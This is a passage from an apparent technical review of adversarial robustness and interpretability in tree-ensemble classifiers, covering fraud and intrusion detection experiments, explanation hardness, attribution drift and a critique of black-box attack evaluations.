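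Kireev and colleagues tested the method on three fraud datasets and also trained TabNet, a neural network for tabular data, directly against the same kind of attack. The table lists clean accuracy followed by accuracy under attack.

| Dataset and attacker's budget | LightGBM | LightGBM with embeddings | Random forest with embeddings | TabNet, adversarially trained |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Online payments, $10 | 81.2% / 53.9% | 79.3% / 78.5% | 81.0% / 81.0% | 74.9% / 72.6% |
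| Bank-account applications, $1 | 74.1% / 49.2% | 68.1% / 67.5% | 65.8% / 65.8% | 70.9% / 70.4% |
| Simulated card purchases, $100 | 83.1% / 69.9% | 79.6% / 72.5% | 73.4% / 66.7% | 72.8% / 72.6% |

Unlike the image experiments, these experiments compare robust trees with a robust network on the same data under the same attack. The trees are well ahead on online payments and slightly behind on bank-account applications. On card purchases, LightGBM matches TabNet under attack and is almost seven percentage points more accurate on unaltered records. The bank-account result depends on which network supplies the embeddings. With embeddings from FT-Transformer, a more recent design, boosted stumps reached 71.5% under attack and overtook TabNet.

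The researchers balanced each dataset so that half the records are fraudulent, and only fraudsters attack. A model that lets every fraud through therefore still scores 50%, which is about what undefended LightGBM scores on the first two datasets. The researchers measured these accuracies under specific attacks, so a stronger attack could lower them.

The budgets allow most of the possible changes but exclude some obvious ones. A $10 budget is too small for a stolen card, and a $1 budget won't cover the $10 fake payslip that would change an applicant's stated income. Kireev and colleagues, who chose the budgets, leave open what happens if the prices are wrong.

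Training against the wrong threat model can be worse than no defence. The researchers also tested boosted stumps trained to resist changes measured by the ℓ1 norm, which adds up the sizes of the changes to all features. On online payments, these stumps were 11.1% accurate under attack, while undefended stumps were 44.7% accurate. The ℓ1-trained stumps took almost four hours to train, compared with less than ten minutes for the embeddings and the stumps that used them.

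### Following an attack through feature engineering

An attacker often can't set the model's features directly. For example, a fraud detector takes the raw fields of a payment, such as its amount, time and card number, and computes further features from them, such as the number of payments with that card in the past 24 hours. Changing only that number from 5 to 12 would make it inconsistent with the card's payment history. To raise the real count, a fraudster would have to make or move seven other payments, which would also change the features of those payments.

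In *Adversarial training for tabular data with attack propagation*, Melo, Bravo and colleagues (2023) therefore alter only the raw fields and then update everything computed from them. Most of the team worked at Feedzai, a fraud-detection company. Some updates are exact. For example, if a card has spent €1,200 in the past hour and the attacker lowers the current payment from €100 to €50, the total becomes €1,150. If the attacker switches to another stolen card, the count of recent payments goes back to one.

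Changing the time of a payment is harder, because it changes which other payments fall within the past hour or day. Recomputing the totals during training would take too long, so the researchers estimated them. They looked up the average total at the new time for a busy merchant, and used a regression model to predict the new value for a single card. They dropped the features that the regression models predicted poorly and found no significant loss in the detector's performance.

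The researchers asked fraud experts how difficult each change would be and turned the answers into costs that add up to 100:

| Change | Cost |
|---|---|
| Network details, such as the IP address | 3 |
| Location | 4 |
| Time of payment | up to 18 |
| Amount | up to 26 |
| New card number, other card details unchanged | 33 |
| Entirely different card | 49 |

The data came from a payment network and included about 34 million online transactions, of which 1.2% were fraudulent. The detector was a LightGBM model with about 250 engineered features. The researchers trained it on the first ten weeks of data, tuned it on the next four and tested it on the last six. It caught 58% of fraud while falsely flagging 1% of legitimate payments. Trying random changes fooled it in 20% to 80% of cases, depending on the attacker's budget, and the success rate jumped when the budget covered a new card number.

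Each round of adversarial training attacked 5% of the fraudulent payments in the training data and then updated the trees. Without it, moderate attacks reduced performance by about 30%, and the most aggressive ones left the detector no better than guessing. The robust models avoided most of this damage but performed 4% to 7% worse when nobody attacked. If moderate attacks cause a robust model no further loss, it performs better overall than the standard model once such attacks make up roughly 13% to 23% of fraud.

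Training against an attacker with a larger budget did not always make models more robust. Models trained with budgets of 65 and 82 were about equally robust, partly because both budgets allow the same kinds of change. A model trained with a budget of 30, which does not allow changing cards, resisted small attacks better than models trained with larger budgets. A bank therefore needs to know which attacks fraudsters can afford before it chooses a training budget.

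Adversarial training was less effective than worst-case boosting in every two-class experiment by Andriushchenko and Hein. But their method assumes that each feature can move independently within a fixed range, whereas a new card changes many engineered features at once, by large amounts. Attacking the raw fields accounts for these joint changes but provides no guarantee. Melo and colleagues tested their models with the same kind of search they had used in training, so a fraudster with a better search could do more damage. Other researchers can't easily check this, because the payment data is private.

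## In what sense are robust tree ensembles interpretable?

A bank can examine its own fraud detector even if outsiders can't, and this is one reason people choose trees over neural networks. Andriushchenko and Hein describe robust stumps and trees as much easier to interpret than networks. "Interpretable" can mean several things. It can mean that a person can read the whole model and work out any prediction by hand. For a model too large for that, it can mean that a person can still inspect parts of it, such as its thresholds. It can also mean that a separate method can explain single predictions, even if nobody could read the model. Which of these is possible depends mostly on the number and depth of the trees.

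### Models small enough to read

The lender's three-leaf tree is readable in the strictest sense, because a loan officer can follow it without a computer. The officer can also see how robust a decision is. For example, an applicant whose debt is 41% of income is one percentage point from the threshold.

Some robust ensembles are almost as small. The table gives the sizes and robust test errors of the robust models that Andriushchenko and Hein trained. They trained the stumps on the exact worst-case loss, and the trees have up to four levels.

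| Dataset | Stumps | Robust error | Trees | Robust error |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 2 | 10.9% | 46 | 6.6% |
| Diabetes | 1 | 31.8% | 9 | 35.7% |
| Cod-rna | 16 | 22.6% | 36 | 21.3% |
| MNIST, 2 against 6 | 83 | 9.2% | 88 | 3.8% |

A doctor could memorise the two breast-cancer stumps. An attacker can make them misclassify 15 of the 137 test patients, compared with 9 for the 46 trees. Those trees have up to 736 leaves in total, so nobody could follow a prediction through them by hand. On cod-rna, the stumps' robust accuracy is only 1.3 percentage points lower.

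### One curve per feature

An ensemble of stumps stays fairly easy to read as it grows, because its score is a sum with one term for each feature. Each term is a step function that a person can plot. In the earlier three-stump example, two plots describe the whole model. The plot for x₁ starts at 0.1, rises to 1.1 at the first threshold and falls to 0.3 at the second. The plot for x₂ rises from 0.05 to 0.4.

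A reader can also use the curves to check robustness. The exact method for stumps amounts to finding the lowest point within ε of the input on each chart (or the highest, if the correct label is −1) and adding up the results. Odd shapes are also easy to spot. For example, if x₁ were income, a lender would want to know why the score falls again at higher incomes.

With deeper trees, one curve per feature is no longer enough to describe the model, because the effect of one feature can depend on another. In the lender's tree, crossing 40% debt changes the score only if income is at least €30,000. Having many features also makes the charts hard to take in. The 83 stumps for telling 2s from 6s could involve 83 different pixels, and a person could understand each chart without understanding the whole model.

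### What the thresholds reveal

We can still inspect the parts of larger ensembles. Andriushchenko and Hein plotted histograms of the thresholds in their models for 2s and 6s. The ordinary boosted trees almost always split near 0 or 1, while the robust trees almost always split between 0.3 and 0.7.

This difference matters because more than 80% of MNIST pixels are exactly 0 or 1. At ε = 0.3, an attacker can raise a black pixel from 0 to 0.3 or lower a white one from 1 to 0.7. Neither change crosses a threshold at 0.5, but a change too small to see can cross a threshold at 0.02. Some images fooled the ordinary trees after a change of 0.004 per pixel, a single grey level out of 255. Fooling the robust trees typically took a change of just over 0.3 per pixel.

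Adversarial training moved many thresholds towards the middle but left quite a few near 0 and 1. Robust error fell in the same order, from 89.6% for ordinary trees to 15.1% after adversarial training and 3.8% for the robust trees.

Inspecting the trees can also reveal faults that don't show up in a test score. For example, counts of how often the trees split on each pixel showed that the traffic-sign models relied on a few pixels.

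A histogram of thresholds is harder to interpret for tabular data. Incomes don't cluster at the two ends of their range, so there is no empty middle where every threshold is safe. A lender would need to count how many applicants lie within ε of each threshold. The histogram also omits the leaf values, and a badly placed threshold does little harm if crossing it changes the score by only 0.01.

### Does separated data allow small robust trees?

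Moshkovitz, Yang and Chaudhuri (2021), in *Connecting Interpretability and Robustness in Decision Trees through Separation*, ask what guarantees that a model can be both small and robust. They start with r-separated data, in which any two rows with different labels differ by at least 2r in some feature. The ℓ∞ balls of radius r around rows with different labels then don't overlap, so a model could in principle classify every point in these balls correctly.

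Separation guarantees that a robust tree exists, but the tree may be large. With d features ranging from −1 to 1, a tree can cut each feature into intervals about r wide and label every resulting box correctly. This takes at most 6d/r levels, regardless of the number of rows. For 20 features and r = 0.1, the bound is 1,200 levels.

For some separated data, no small tree is accurate. Moshkovitz and colleagues give the example of rows in which every feature is −1 or +1 and the label depends on whether the number of +1s is odd or even. With 20 features, any tree that classifies 60% of these rows correctly has a size of at least 105,000.

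A small model does exist under a stronger condition, linear separability with a margin γ. This means that some set of weights w, whose absolute values add up to 1, gives y(w·x) ≥ γ for every row. At least one test on a single feature must then do better than guessing. To see why, reverse features where necessary so that no weight is negative. Pick a feature at random, with probability equal to its weight, and pick a threshold at random between −1 and 1. A row with label +1 is above the threshold on feature i with probability (1 + xᵢ)/2, so the random test is right with probability

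Σ wᵢ(1 + xᵢ)/2 = 1/2 + (w·x)/2 ≥ 1/2 + γ/2

The same bound holds for rows with label −1. If a randomly chosen test is right this often on average, at least one test must be right at least that often.

Boosting can combine such tests into a risk score, which is a list of conditions that each add points. In the model for a bank's marketing campaign, every client starts at −7. A client gains 4 points if the bank has called before, 2 if the previous call succeeded and 2 if the call came in the first quarter. A client who meets only these conditions scores +1, so the model predicts that they will open an account. The number of conditions needed grows as 1/γ² and doesn't depend on the number of features.

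The risk score is also easy to make robust. Raising a feature can only add points, so the worst attack on a row with label +1 lowers every feature as far as the budget allows. Before training, Moshkovitz and colleagues shift the rows with label +1 down in this way and the rows with label −1 up. Their guarantee covers changes of up to γ/2.

They tested both conditions on 13 datasets, with features rescaled to between 0 and 1. Eight were r-separated, and the other five became r-separated after between 3% and 32% of their rows were removed. But one can infer little about new rows even from good separation. In the diabetes data, the closest patients with different labels are 0.11 apart, so some model classifies every recorded patient correctly under perturbations of up to ε = 0.05. The lowest robust test error that Andriushchenko and Hein found at that budget was 30.5%.

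The stronger condition fits the data less well. Moshkovitz and colleagues had to remove up to 35% of the rows to make the datasets linearly separable, and the remaining margins were often tiny. For breast-cancer, γ was 0.0003, so the guarantee covers changes of only 0.00015, and 1/γ² is about 11 million. Only four datasets had margins above 0.1, and all or nearly all of their columns hold just 0 or 1. The guarantee adds little there, since a split at 0.5 on such a column already withstands any change smaller than 0.5.

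The algorithm often does better in practice than it is guaranteed to. The table compares it with a single robust tree from the four-case method, on the five datasets with the most varied features. Size is the number of tests in the tree or of terms in the risk score. Distance is the average smallest change that flips a correct prediction.

| Dataset | Robust tree: size, accuracy, distance | Risk score: size, accuracy, distance |
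|---|---|---|
| Breast-cancer | 7.4, 94%, 0.29 | 11.0, 96%, 0.27 |
| Diabetes | 27.9, 73%, 0.08 | 2.1, 65%, 0.15 |
| Heart disease | 13.6, 79%, 0.31 | 9.5, 82%, 0.32 |
| Ionosphere | 8.6, 92%, 0.25 | 6.8, 86%, 0.28 |
| Spam | 72.3, 87%, 0.04 | 5.6, 79%, 0.05 |

On the heart data, the risk score is smaller, more accurate and more robust. On the diabetes data, it is no more accurate than predicting the same outcome for every patient. The spam model is small enough to read, but its accuracy is eight percentage points lower.

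### A readable tree is one of many

Reading a small tree shows how it decides, but other trees may be just as accurate and use different columns. In *The Double-Edged Nature of the Rashomon Set for Trustworthy Machine Learning*, Hsu, Chen and colleagues (2026) study all the near-optimal trees for a dataset together. This collection, called the Rashomon set, contains every tree whose training error plus a penalty for size is within a small tolerance of the best.

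The six datasets cover income, bank marketing, credit, diabetes and reoffending. Even with a tight limit on depth, the sets contained between about 100,000 and 1.5 million trees, so a column that the best tree ignores may still be relevant.

Hsu and colleagues attacked the best tree for each dataset and then tested the others on the same altered records. They measured each tree's distance from the best one as the share of unaltered records on which their predictions differed. Trees further from the attacked tree tended to be more robust to its adversarial examples. The rank correlation was positive on all six datasets and above 0.7 on four.

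This is partly because two trees' error rates on the altered records can't differ by more than the share of those records on which the trees disagree. A tree that nearly always agrees with the attacked tree on these records must therefore fail about as often. Disagreement on unaltered records is only a rough substitute for disagreement on altered ones. On the income and marketing data, some trees that agreed with the best tree on every unaltered record still did well on the altered ones.

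A bank could use this by switching to a different tree after it detects an attack, but the new tree is safe only until the attacker targets it. On three of the datasets, Hsu and colleagues attacked every tree directly and let the attacker flip one yes/no column per record. All but one tree lost at least 60 percentage points of accuracy. These were ordinary sparse trees without robust training, and a tree that relies on few columns gives each column a lot of influence.

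Publishing many of the trees can also expose the training data. When Hsu and colleagues trained sets of trees on 100 records, an attack could reconstruct those records more accurately as they released more trees, especially if the trees differed from one another.

### How hard it is to explain one prediction

When an ensemble is too large to read, people usually explain single predictions instead. *What makes an Ensemble (Un) Interpretable?* (Bassan, Amir and colleagues, 2025) studies how much computation such explanations need, but not whether a person would understand them.

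One kind of explanation is a sufficient reason, a set of features whose values determine the prediction whatever the other features are. For the applicant with debt at 41% of income, the debt ratio alone is a sufficient reason for refusal. Even with the best possible income and years in the job, the lender's three-part ensemble would give a score of −0.1. Another kind is a contrastive reason, a set of features that could reverse the prediction if they changed. The debt ratio is also a contrastive reason, since lowering it to 39% would raise the applicant's score to +0.6.

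Sufficient and contrastive reasons are both closely related to robustness. Checking a sufficient reason means checking robustness when the named features stay fixed and the rest can take any value. A contrastive reason identifies an adversarial example, with the budget measured as the number of features changed.

The table shows how hard five questions are to answer for one tree and for an ensemble. "Fast" means that the time needed to answer grows polynomially with the size of the model.

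| Question | One tree | Ensemble |
|---|---|---|
| Do these features settle the prediction? | fast | coNP-complete |
| What is the fewest features that could reverse it? | fast | NP-complete |
| What is the smallest set that settles it? | NP-complete | Σ₂ᵖ-complete |
| What share of rows with these values get the same prediction? | fast | #P-complete |
| What is a feature's Shapley value? | fast | #P-hard |

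None of the ensemble problems has a known polynomial-time solution. The class Σ₂ᵖ is believed to be harder than NP, and #P covers problems of counting solutions. Even a single tree is not always easy to explain, as the third row shows.

The difficulty comes from combining the trees' votes, so using fewer trees helps, but making each tree smaller doesn't remove the difficulty in general. If the number of trees is fixed, four of the five questions can be answered quickly. The third also gets easier, though it remains NP-hard, as it is for a single tree. A computer can check all 262,144 combinations of leaves in three trees with 64 leaves each, but not the roughly 10⁶⁰ combinations in a hundred trees with four leaves each. Bassan and colleagues therefore recommend a few deep trees over many shallow ones when explanations matter.

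A human reader might prefer boosted stumps, since they are the easiest ensembles to draw. Stumps also avoid much of the computational difficulty, because their score is a sum of one term per feature, so the exact robustness method for stumps can check a sufficient reason quickly. For other ensembles, the hardness results describe the worst case, and general-purpose solvers can often still find explanations for real models.

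### How TreeSHAP divides up a score

The Shapley value in the last row of the table comes from game theory, where it divides a payoff among players. Here it divides a model's score among the features. The value for feature i is

φᵢ = Σ_S [ |S|! (n − |S| − 1)! / n! ] · ( v(S ∪ {i}) − v(S) )

where n is the number of features and S runs over every set of features that leaves out i. The quantity v(S) is the average score when the features in S have the applicant's values and the rest come from other people's records. The formula adds the features one at a time, in every possible order, and averages the change that feature i makes.

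The applicant with an income of €31,500, debt at 41% and five years in the job has a score of −0.5. For comparison, Anna and Ben both have debt at 30% and one year in the job, but Anna earns €40,000 and Ben earns €28,000.

| | Compared with Anna | Compared with Ben | Average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Starting score | +0.5 | −1.3 | −0.4 |
| Income | −0.4 | +0.85 | +0.225 |
| Debt ratio | −1.1 | −0.55 | −0.825 |
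| Years in job | +0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 |
| Final score | −0.5 | −0.5 | −0.5 |

In the comparison with Ben, income adds 1.4 if it changes before the debt ratio and 0.3 if it changes after, for an average of 0.85. The applicant's income counts against them in one comparison and for them in the other, so an attribution is meaningful only alongside the records used for comparison.

With 20 features, the formula has more than 500,000 terms per feature. TreeSHAP, a method designed for trees, avoids listing them. Because the Shapley values of a sum equal the sum of the Shapley values of its parts, TreeSHAP can handle each tree separately and add the results. Within each tree, only the features it tests matter. TreeSHAP explains the total score before the model turns it into a class, while the hardness result of Bassan and colleagues concerns the final class, so the two are consistent.

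### When the explanation changes but the decision doesn't

Suppose the applicant's income rises from €31,500 to €32,500 while the debt ratio stays at 41%. The lender still refuses the loan. But in the comparison with Anna, the attribution for income goes from −0.4 to zero, so low income disappears from the explanation.

Rajhans and Khawarev (2026), in *Beyond Gradient-Based Attacks*, measure this kind of drift in models that detect phishing and network intrusions. Security analysts use attributions to decide how to handle an alert, so a misleading explanation can send them to the wrong part of a record. For each budget ε, the researchers average the absolute change in attribution over the test records and features to get the drift D(ε). Their Explainability Stability Index is

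ESI = 1 − (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max D(ε)/D(ε_max) dε

The index is 0.5 if drift grows linearly with the budget, close to 0 if it reaches its maximum almost at once, and close to 1 if it stays near zero until just before the largest budget, which was 0.3 standard deviations per feature. The table gives the index under two black-box attacks: ZOO, which estimates gradients from the model's outputs, and Square Attack, which makes random changes and keeps those that help.

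| Dataset | Random forest, ZOO | XGBoost, ZOO | Random forest, Square | XGBoost, Square |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | 0.287 | 0.111 | 0.230 | 0.117 |
| UNSW-NB15 | 0.142 | 0.068 | 0.184 | 0.155 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | 0.214 | 0.159 | about 0.105 | about 0.105 |
| HIKARI-2021 | 0.140 | 0.056 | 0.093 | 0.176 |

All the values are low, which means most of the drift appears at small budgets. With the study's ten evenly spaced budgets, the lowest possible score is 0.056 if drift never shrinks as the budget grows. At the smallest change tested, 0.033 standard deviations, XGBoost's attributions on HIKARI-2021 had therefore already drifted about as far as they did at any larger budget. They drifted even though ZOO hardly affected XGBoost's accuracy on that dataset.

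Rajhans and Khawarev also conclude that XGBoost's explanations are less stable than a random forest's, but the evidence is weak. The index divides each model's drift by that model's own maximum, so it describes only the shape of the curve. A model whose attributions barely move can score the same as one whose attributions change completely.

On HIKARI-2021 under Square Attack, XGBoost's drift was about ten times the forest's in absolute terms, but XGBoost got the better score because its drift grew more gradually. Rajhans and Khawarev call this reversal an artefact of the scaling. But the same scaling produced the scores that favour the forest, so those scores are no more reliable as a ranking. Absolute drift isn't a reliable ranking either, because TreeSHAP measures XGBoost's attributions in log-odds and the forest's in probabilities.

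The ranking also varies with the random seed. Under ZOO, the forest scored higher in all five runs on UNSW-NB15, in four on phishing and HIKARI-2021, and in three on NF-ToN-IoT. A more useful measure for an analyst who reads only the top few features in an explanation would be how often an attack changes which features those are.

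## Why do attacks designed for neural networks misjudge trees?

ZOO and Square Attack, the two attacks behind those drift figures, also give different estimates of how easy the models are to fool. On the phishing data, XGBoost's accuracy averaged over a range of budgets is 98% under ZOO and 36% under Square Attack. The model and the limits on each change are the same, so the difference comes from the attacks. ZOO, like most attacks on neural networks, follows the slope of the model's score, but a tree ensemble's score is flat almost everywhere.

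### Flat scores give no direction

The fast gradient sign method (FGSM) and projected gradient descent (PGD) need a nonzero gradient to change a record. Tree ensembles don't provide one, so both attacks leave every record unchanged. An evaluator who ran either attack on trees would report a robust accuracy equal to the clean accuracy.

ZOO doesn't need the model's gradient, but it tries to reconstruct it. Chen, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *ZOO*, wanted to attack image classifiers that reveal their scores and nothing else. Their method compares the scores f at two very close points on either side of the input:

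slope for feature i ≈ [f(x + h·eᵢ) − f(x − h·eᵢ)] / 2h

Here eᵢ means that only feature i changes, and h is the width of the probe. For the lender's applicant with debt at 41% of income, if h is 0.1 percentage points, both scores are −0.5 and the estimated slope is zero. If h is two points, the scores at 43% and 39% are −0.5 and +0.6, and the estimate correctly shows that less debt raises the score. A smaller h gives a more accurate slope on a smooth function, but on a tree ensemble it makes the probe less likely to cross a threshold.

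### What each attack needs from a model

| Attack | What it needs | How it chooses a change |
|---|---|---|
| FGSM and PGD | Gradients | Follow the slope of the loss |
| ZOO | Scores | Estimates the slope from nearby scores |
| Square Attack | Scores | Tries random changes at the limit of the budget and keeps those that help |
| HopSkipJump | Decisions | Finds the decision boundary and moves along it towards the original input |

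Andriushchenko, Croce and colleagues (2019) designed *Square Attack* for models whose gradients are useless or misleading. On an image, each attempt changes a square patch of pixels by the maximum allowed amount, and the attack keeps the change if it reduces the correct class's lead. A jump of that size crosses every threshold between the old and new values, so flat regions are much less of an obstacle.

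The attack is less suited to tables than to images for two reasons. Neighbouring pixels usually belong to the same object, but the order of columns in a table is arbitrary. The attack also mostly tries values at the two ends of the range within which each feature can change. Suppose a model approves applicants with debt between 38% and 39% and refuses everyone else. For an applicant at 41% who can move by four points, the attack would try 37% and 45% and miss the values that would be approved.

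HopSkipJump, which Chen, Jordan and Wainwright (2019) introduced in *HopSkipJumpAttack*, works even if the model outputs only "approve" or "refuse". According to *Back in Black* (2021), a comparison of black-box attacks, it adds random noise to the record until the decision changes, then searches between the noisy record and the original for a point on the decision boundary. It then estimates the boundary's direction from the decisions around that point and uses this to find an adversarial example closer to the original. This can work on trees because a tiny change at the boundary does alter the decision.

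The boundary of a tree ensemble is jagged because it follows the edges of boxes. In *An Efficient Adversarial Attack for Tree Ensembles*, Zhang, Zhang and Hsieh (2020) point out that reaching a closer adversarial example may require first moving along the boundary away from the original input, which attacks like HopSkipJump don't do. They compared the smallest changes HopSkipJump found with the exact minimum, for both ordinary and robustly trained boosted trees, with all features ranging from 0 to 1.

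| Dataset | Ordinary trees: exact | HopSkipJump | Robust trees: exact | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Forest cover | 0.028 | 0.074 | 0.045 | 0.080 |
| Web spam | 0.0008 | 0.023 | 0.015 | 0.043 |
| Fashion-MNIST | 0.013 | 0.065 | 0.076 | 0.154 |

On web spam, HopSkipJump makes the ordinary trees look 29 times as robust as they are. It also misses most of the benefit of robust training, which raised the exact distance about 19-fold but HopSkipJump's distance less than twofold. These ratios are approximate because the exact solver was slow and some of its averages cover fewer records.

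Zhang and colleagues' own attack uses the structure of the trees. It starts from an adversarial example and changes the leaf that the input reaches in one tree at a time, always choosing the change that brings the input closest to the original. The distance from the original to the adversarial example it found was 14% above the exact minimum on forest cover and 25% above it on web spam.

### One model, three very different scores

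Rajhans and Khawarey tested all three black-box attacks on XGBoost and random forests in July 2026, using four security datasets. One has 10,000 web addresses, some of them phishing sites, with 48 features each. The other three contain network traffic: UNSW-NB15 (82,332 records, 43 features), NF-ToN-IoT (40,000 sampled records, 10 features) and HIKARI-2021 (20,000 sampled records of encrypted traffic, 83 features).

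They ran each attack at ten budgets from zero to 0.3 standard deviations per feature, and summarised the results in a Robustness Index:

RI = (1/ε_max) ∫₀^ε_max Acc(ε) dε

Acc(ε) is the accuracy under attack at budget ε, so the index is the average accuracy across the budgets.

| Dataset | Model | Clean accuracy | ZOO | Square Attack | HopSkipJump |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Phishing | Random forest | 0.977 | 0.915 | 0.793 | 0.805 |
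| | XGBoost | 0.981 | 0.980 | 0.362 | 0.653 |
| UNSW-NB15 | Random forest | 0.964 | 0.806 | 0.184 | 0.844 |
| | XGBoost | 0.974 | 0.886 | 0.299 | 0.806 |
| NF-ToN-IoT | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.679 | 0.482 | 0.517 |
| | XGBoost | 0.998 | 0.973 | 0.460 | 0.516 |
| HIKARI-2021 | Random forest | 0.998 | 0.654 | 0.492 | 0.619 |
| | XGBoost | 0.999 | 0.997 | 0.438 | 0.894 |

Researchers who used only ZOO would conclude that XGBoost is almost impossible to fool on three of the four datasets, and more robust than the forest on all of them. The gap between XGBoost's scores under ZOO and Square Attack was consistent across five random seeds, averaging between 0.53 and 0.58 on every dataset with a standard deviation of at most 0.035.

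The index doesn't show how accuracy changes with the perturbation budget ε. A score of 0.33 could come from a model that is always right up to ε = 0.1 and always wrong beyond it, or from one that is right a third of the time at every budget. A security team that expects only small changes would much prefer the first model.

Rajhans and Khawarey suggest that ZOO does better against forests because averaging many trees makes the decision boundary smoother. A forest's score is still constant inside each box, but the boxes may be smaller. On the phishing data, the forest's trees had up to 12 levels (4,095 tests in a full tree) and XGBoost's had up to six (63 tests), so even a short probe may often cross a threshold in the forest.

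### Why more queries didn't rescue ZOO

Rajhans and Khawarey tested whether ZOO had failed because it needed more queries. On the phishing data, they first increased the number of features it probed from 6 to all 48, and XGBoost's index stayed at 0.970. They then let ZOO re-estimate the slope and step again, from 20 up to 200 times, and the index stayed at 0.920. The forest's index fell from 0.957 to 0.926 in the first test and from 0.843 to 0.820 in the second. On UNSW-NB15, probing more features lowered XGBoost's index from 0.964 to 0.852, still well above the 0.299 reached with Square Attack.

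These tests rule out a shortage of queries as the cause, but they don't show that every gradient estimate must fail on XGBoost. They varied the number of probes but not their width, which the paper doesn't state. If the probes are too narrow to reach a split threshold, even 200 of them at the same point will give a gradient estimate of zero.

Gradient estimates can succeed if they use points further from the input. Castiglione, Ding and colleagues (2022), in *Scalable Whitebox Attacks on Tree-based Models*, tested NES, which estimates a gradient from the scores at randomly chosen points around the input. On US census data, it cut XGBoost's accuracy from 85% to 1% at the smallest budget tested, while random changes left accuracy at 45%. Another approach is to estimate the slope of a quantity that isn't flat, such as the distance to the decision boundary. *Robust Decision Trees Against Adversarial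 Examples* describes an attack that does this and then tries to shorten that distance.

Castiglione and colleagues also found a way to use true gradients. They make a smooth copy of the ensemble in which a record goes partly down both branches of each test. The share that goes to the high side is

sigmoid((x_j − v) / (τσ_j))

where v is the threshold, σ_j is the standard deviation of feature j, and the temperature τ controls the amount of smoothing. If τσ_j is one percentage point of debt, an applicant at 41% goes 73% to the high-debt leaf and 27% to the low-debt leaf. The lender's tree then scores −0.20 instead of −0.5, and the score rises steadily as the debt falls, so the gradient points the right way.

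The temperature needs tuning because if it is too low, the copy is nearly as flat as the original, and if it is too high, changes that fool the copy no longer fool the real trees. On the census data, the smoothed attack also left XGBoost with about 1% accuracy, and it ran more than ten times faster than NES. But on German credit data at the same budget, a genetic search was stronger, leaving XGBoost with 25% accuracy, compared with 42% for the smoothed attack.

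### A step size that made PGD too weak

Rajhans and Khawarey also attacked a small neural network with FGSM and PGD. PGD refines FGSM over many steps and should do at least as much damage, but it did less on phishing, where the network's index was 0.725 under PGD and 0.610 under FGSM. The same pattern appeared in their February paper, *Empirical Analysis of Adversarial Robustness and Explainability Drift in Cybersecurity Classifiers* (2026). At the largest budget, the phishing network kept about 72% accuracy under PGD and 30% under FGSM.

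According to the July study, the problem was PGD's step size. PGD took ten steps of 0.01 standard deviations, so it could move a feature by at most 0.10. FGSM moved every feature by the full budget, up to 0.30. PGD therefore could not use the full budget at six of the ten budgets. The table gives the network's index on UNSW-NB15 for five step sizes.

| Attack | Furthest a feature can move in ten steps | Robustness Index |
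|---|---|---|
| PGD, step 0.005 | 0.05 | 0.776 |
| PGD, step 0.01 | 0.10 | 0.761 |
| PGD, step 0.02 | 0.20 | 0.724 |
| PGD, step 0.05 | 0.30 (the limit) | 0.679 |
| PGD, step 0.10 | 0.30 (the limit) | 0.674 |
| FGSM | 0.30, in one step | 0.713 |

PGD overtakes FGSM once its steps are long enough to cover the largest budget. Rajhans and Khawarey attribute PGD's weaker results to the way it pulls a record back whenever it leaves the allowed range, and they call the effect specific to standardised tables. But they count ten steps of 0.01 as 0.30, when the total is only 0.10, and the same settings would weaken PGD on images too. They propose setting the step size to the budget divided by the number of steps. PGD can then reach the limit only if it never changes direction, so a somewhat larger step would be safer.

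Another example from the February paper shows why evaluators should compare attack results with clean accuracy. After adversarial training, the UNSW-NB15 network had a clean accuracy of 0.73 but an index of 0.92 under PGD. Robust accuracy can't exceed clean accuracy, so either the attack turned some wrong answers into right ones or the calculation was wrong.

### What the scores say about model families

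On phishing, the network's lowest index is 0.610, between the forest's 0.793 and XGBoost's 0.362. These scores don't give a reliable ranking, because the network was tested only with gradient attacks and the trees only with black-box ones. Rajhans and Khawarey did not run black-box attacks on the network because they considered gradient attacks strictly stronger. But Andriushchenko and colleagues found that Square Attack, a black-box method, sometimes beats gradient attacks on networks. Running Square Attack on all three models would have given at least one shared test.

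The attacks on the trees weren't equally thorough either. ZOO could make 980 queries for each phishing record and budget. Square Attack could make 150, whereas its designers allowed up to 10,000 steps. HopSkipJump ran for eight rounds of 20 samples each, on 120 records instead of 300. The study also ran no exact verification, so the forest's true average could be well below 0.793.

The comparison between XGBoost and the forest is fairer because both were tested with the same attacks, but neither model consistently does better. The forest scores higher under Square Attack on three datasets and lower on UNSW-NB15. On HIKARI-2021, XGBoost scores much higher than the forest under HopSkipJump and slightly lower under Square Attack. Each score is an upper limit on the model's robust accuracy, so a model's lowest score across attacks is the most informative.

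Retraining on attacked records can also change which model has the higher index. Rajhans and Khawarey altered phishing records with Square Attack at the largest budget, added them to the training set, which grew by a quarter, and retrained the models. XGBoost's index under Square Attack rose from 0.372 to 0.755, while its clean accuracy fell by 0.1 percentage points. The forest's index fell from 0.769 to 0.720, though on UNSW-NB15 it rose from 0.184 to 0.340.

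Square Attack was used both in training and as the main test, so part of the gain may be resistance to that attack in particular. Under ZOO, XGBoost's phishing score fell from 0.977 to 0.928 after retraining, so an evaluator who relied on ZOO would have concluded that the defence did harm.

### Changes that no real record could contain

All these attacks can change a whole number by a fraction. The study describes the phishing features as having two or three possible values, such as whether a page contains an insecure form. The standard deviation of a yes/no column is at most 0.5, so a budget of 0.3 standard deviations allows a change of at most 0.15. An attacker can turn a 1 into 0.85, a value that no real web page can have.

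Whether changing a value from 1 to 0.85 fools a tree depends on where the tree's threshold lies between 0 and 1. Real records contain only those two values, so every threshold in that gap separates them equally well. With a threshold at 0.5, 0.85 stays on the same side as 1. But if the tree tests whether the value is below 1, 0.85 falls on the other side, and so does 0.99.

XGBoost's default method in recent versions uses values from the training data as thresholds, while the widely used scikit-learn forest puts thresholds halfway between neighbouring values. This difference could account for much of XGBoost's weakness on the phishing data. It could also explain why retraining helped so much with almost no drawback, since training on altered records with values such as 0.85 would tend to move the thresholds away from 1. Rounding each altered record to the nearest possible values and running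 the model again would test this.

If every phishing column had only two or three whole-number values, the original would be the only valid record within the budget. XGBoost's accuracy against valid changes would then be its clean accuracy, 98.1%, instead of an average of 36.2%. In fact, some columns are counts or percentages, so a few valid changes may exist. For example, adding one dash to the address fits the budget only if the standard deviation of the dash-count column is at least 3.3.

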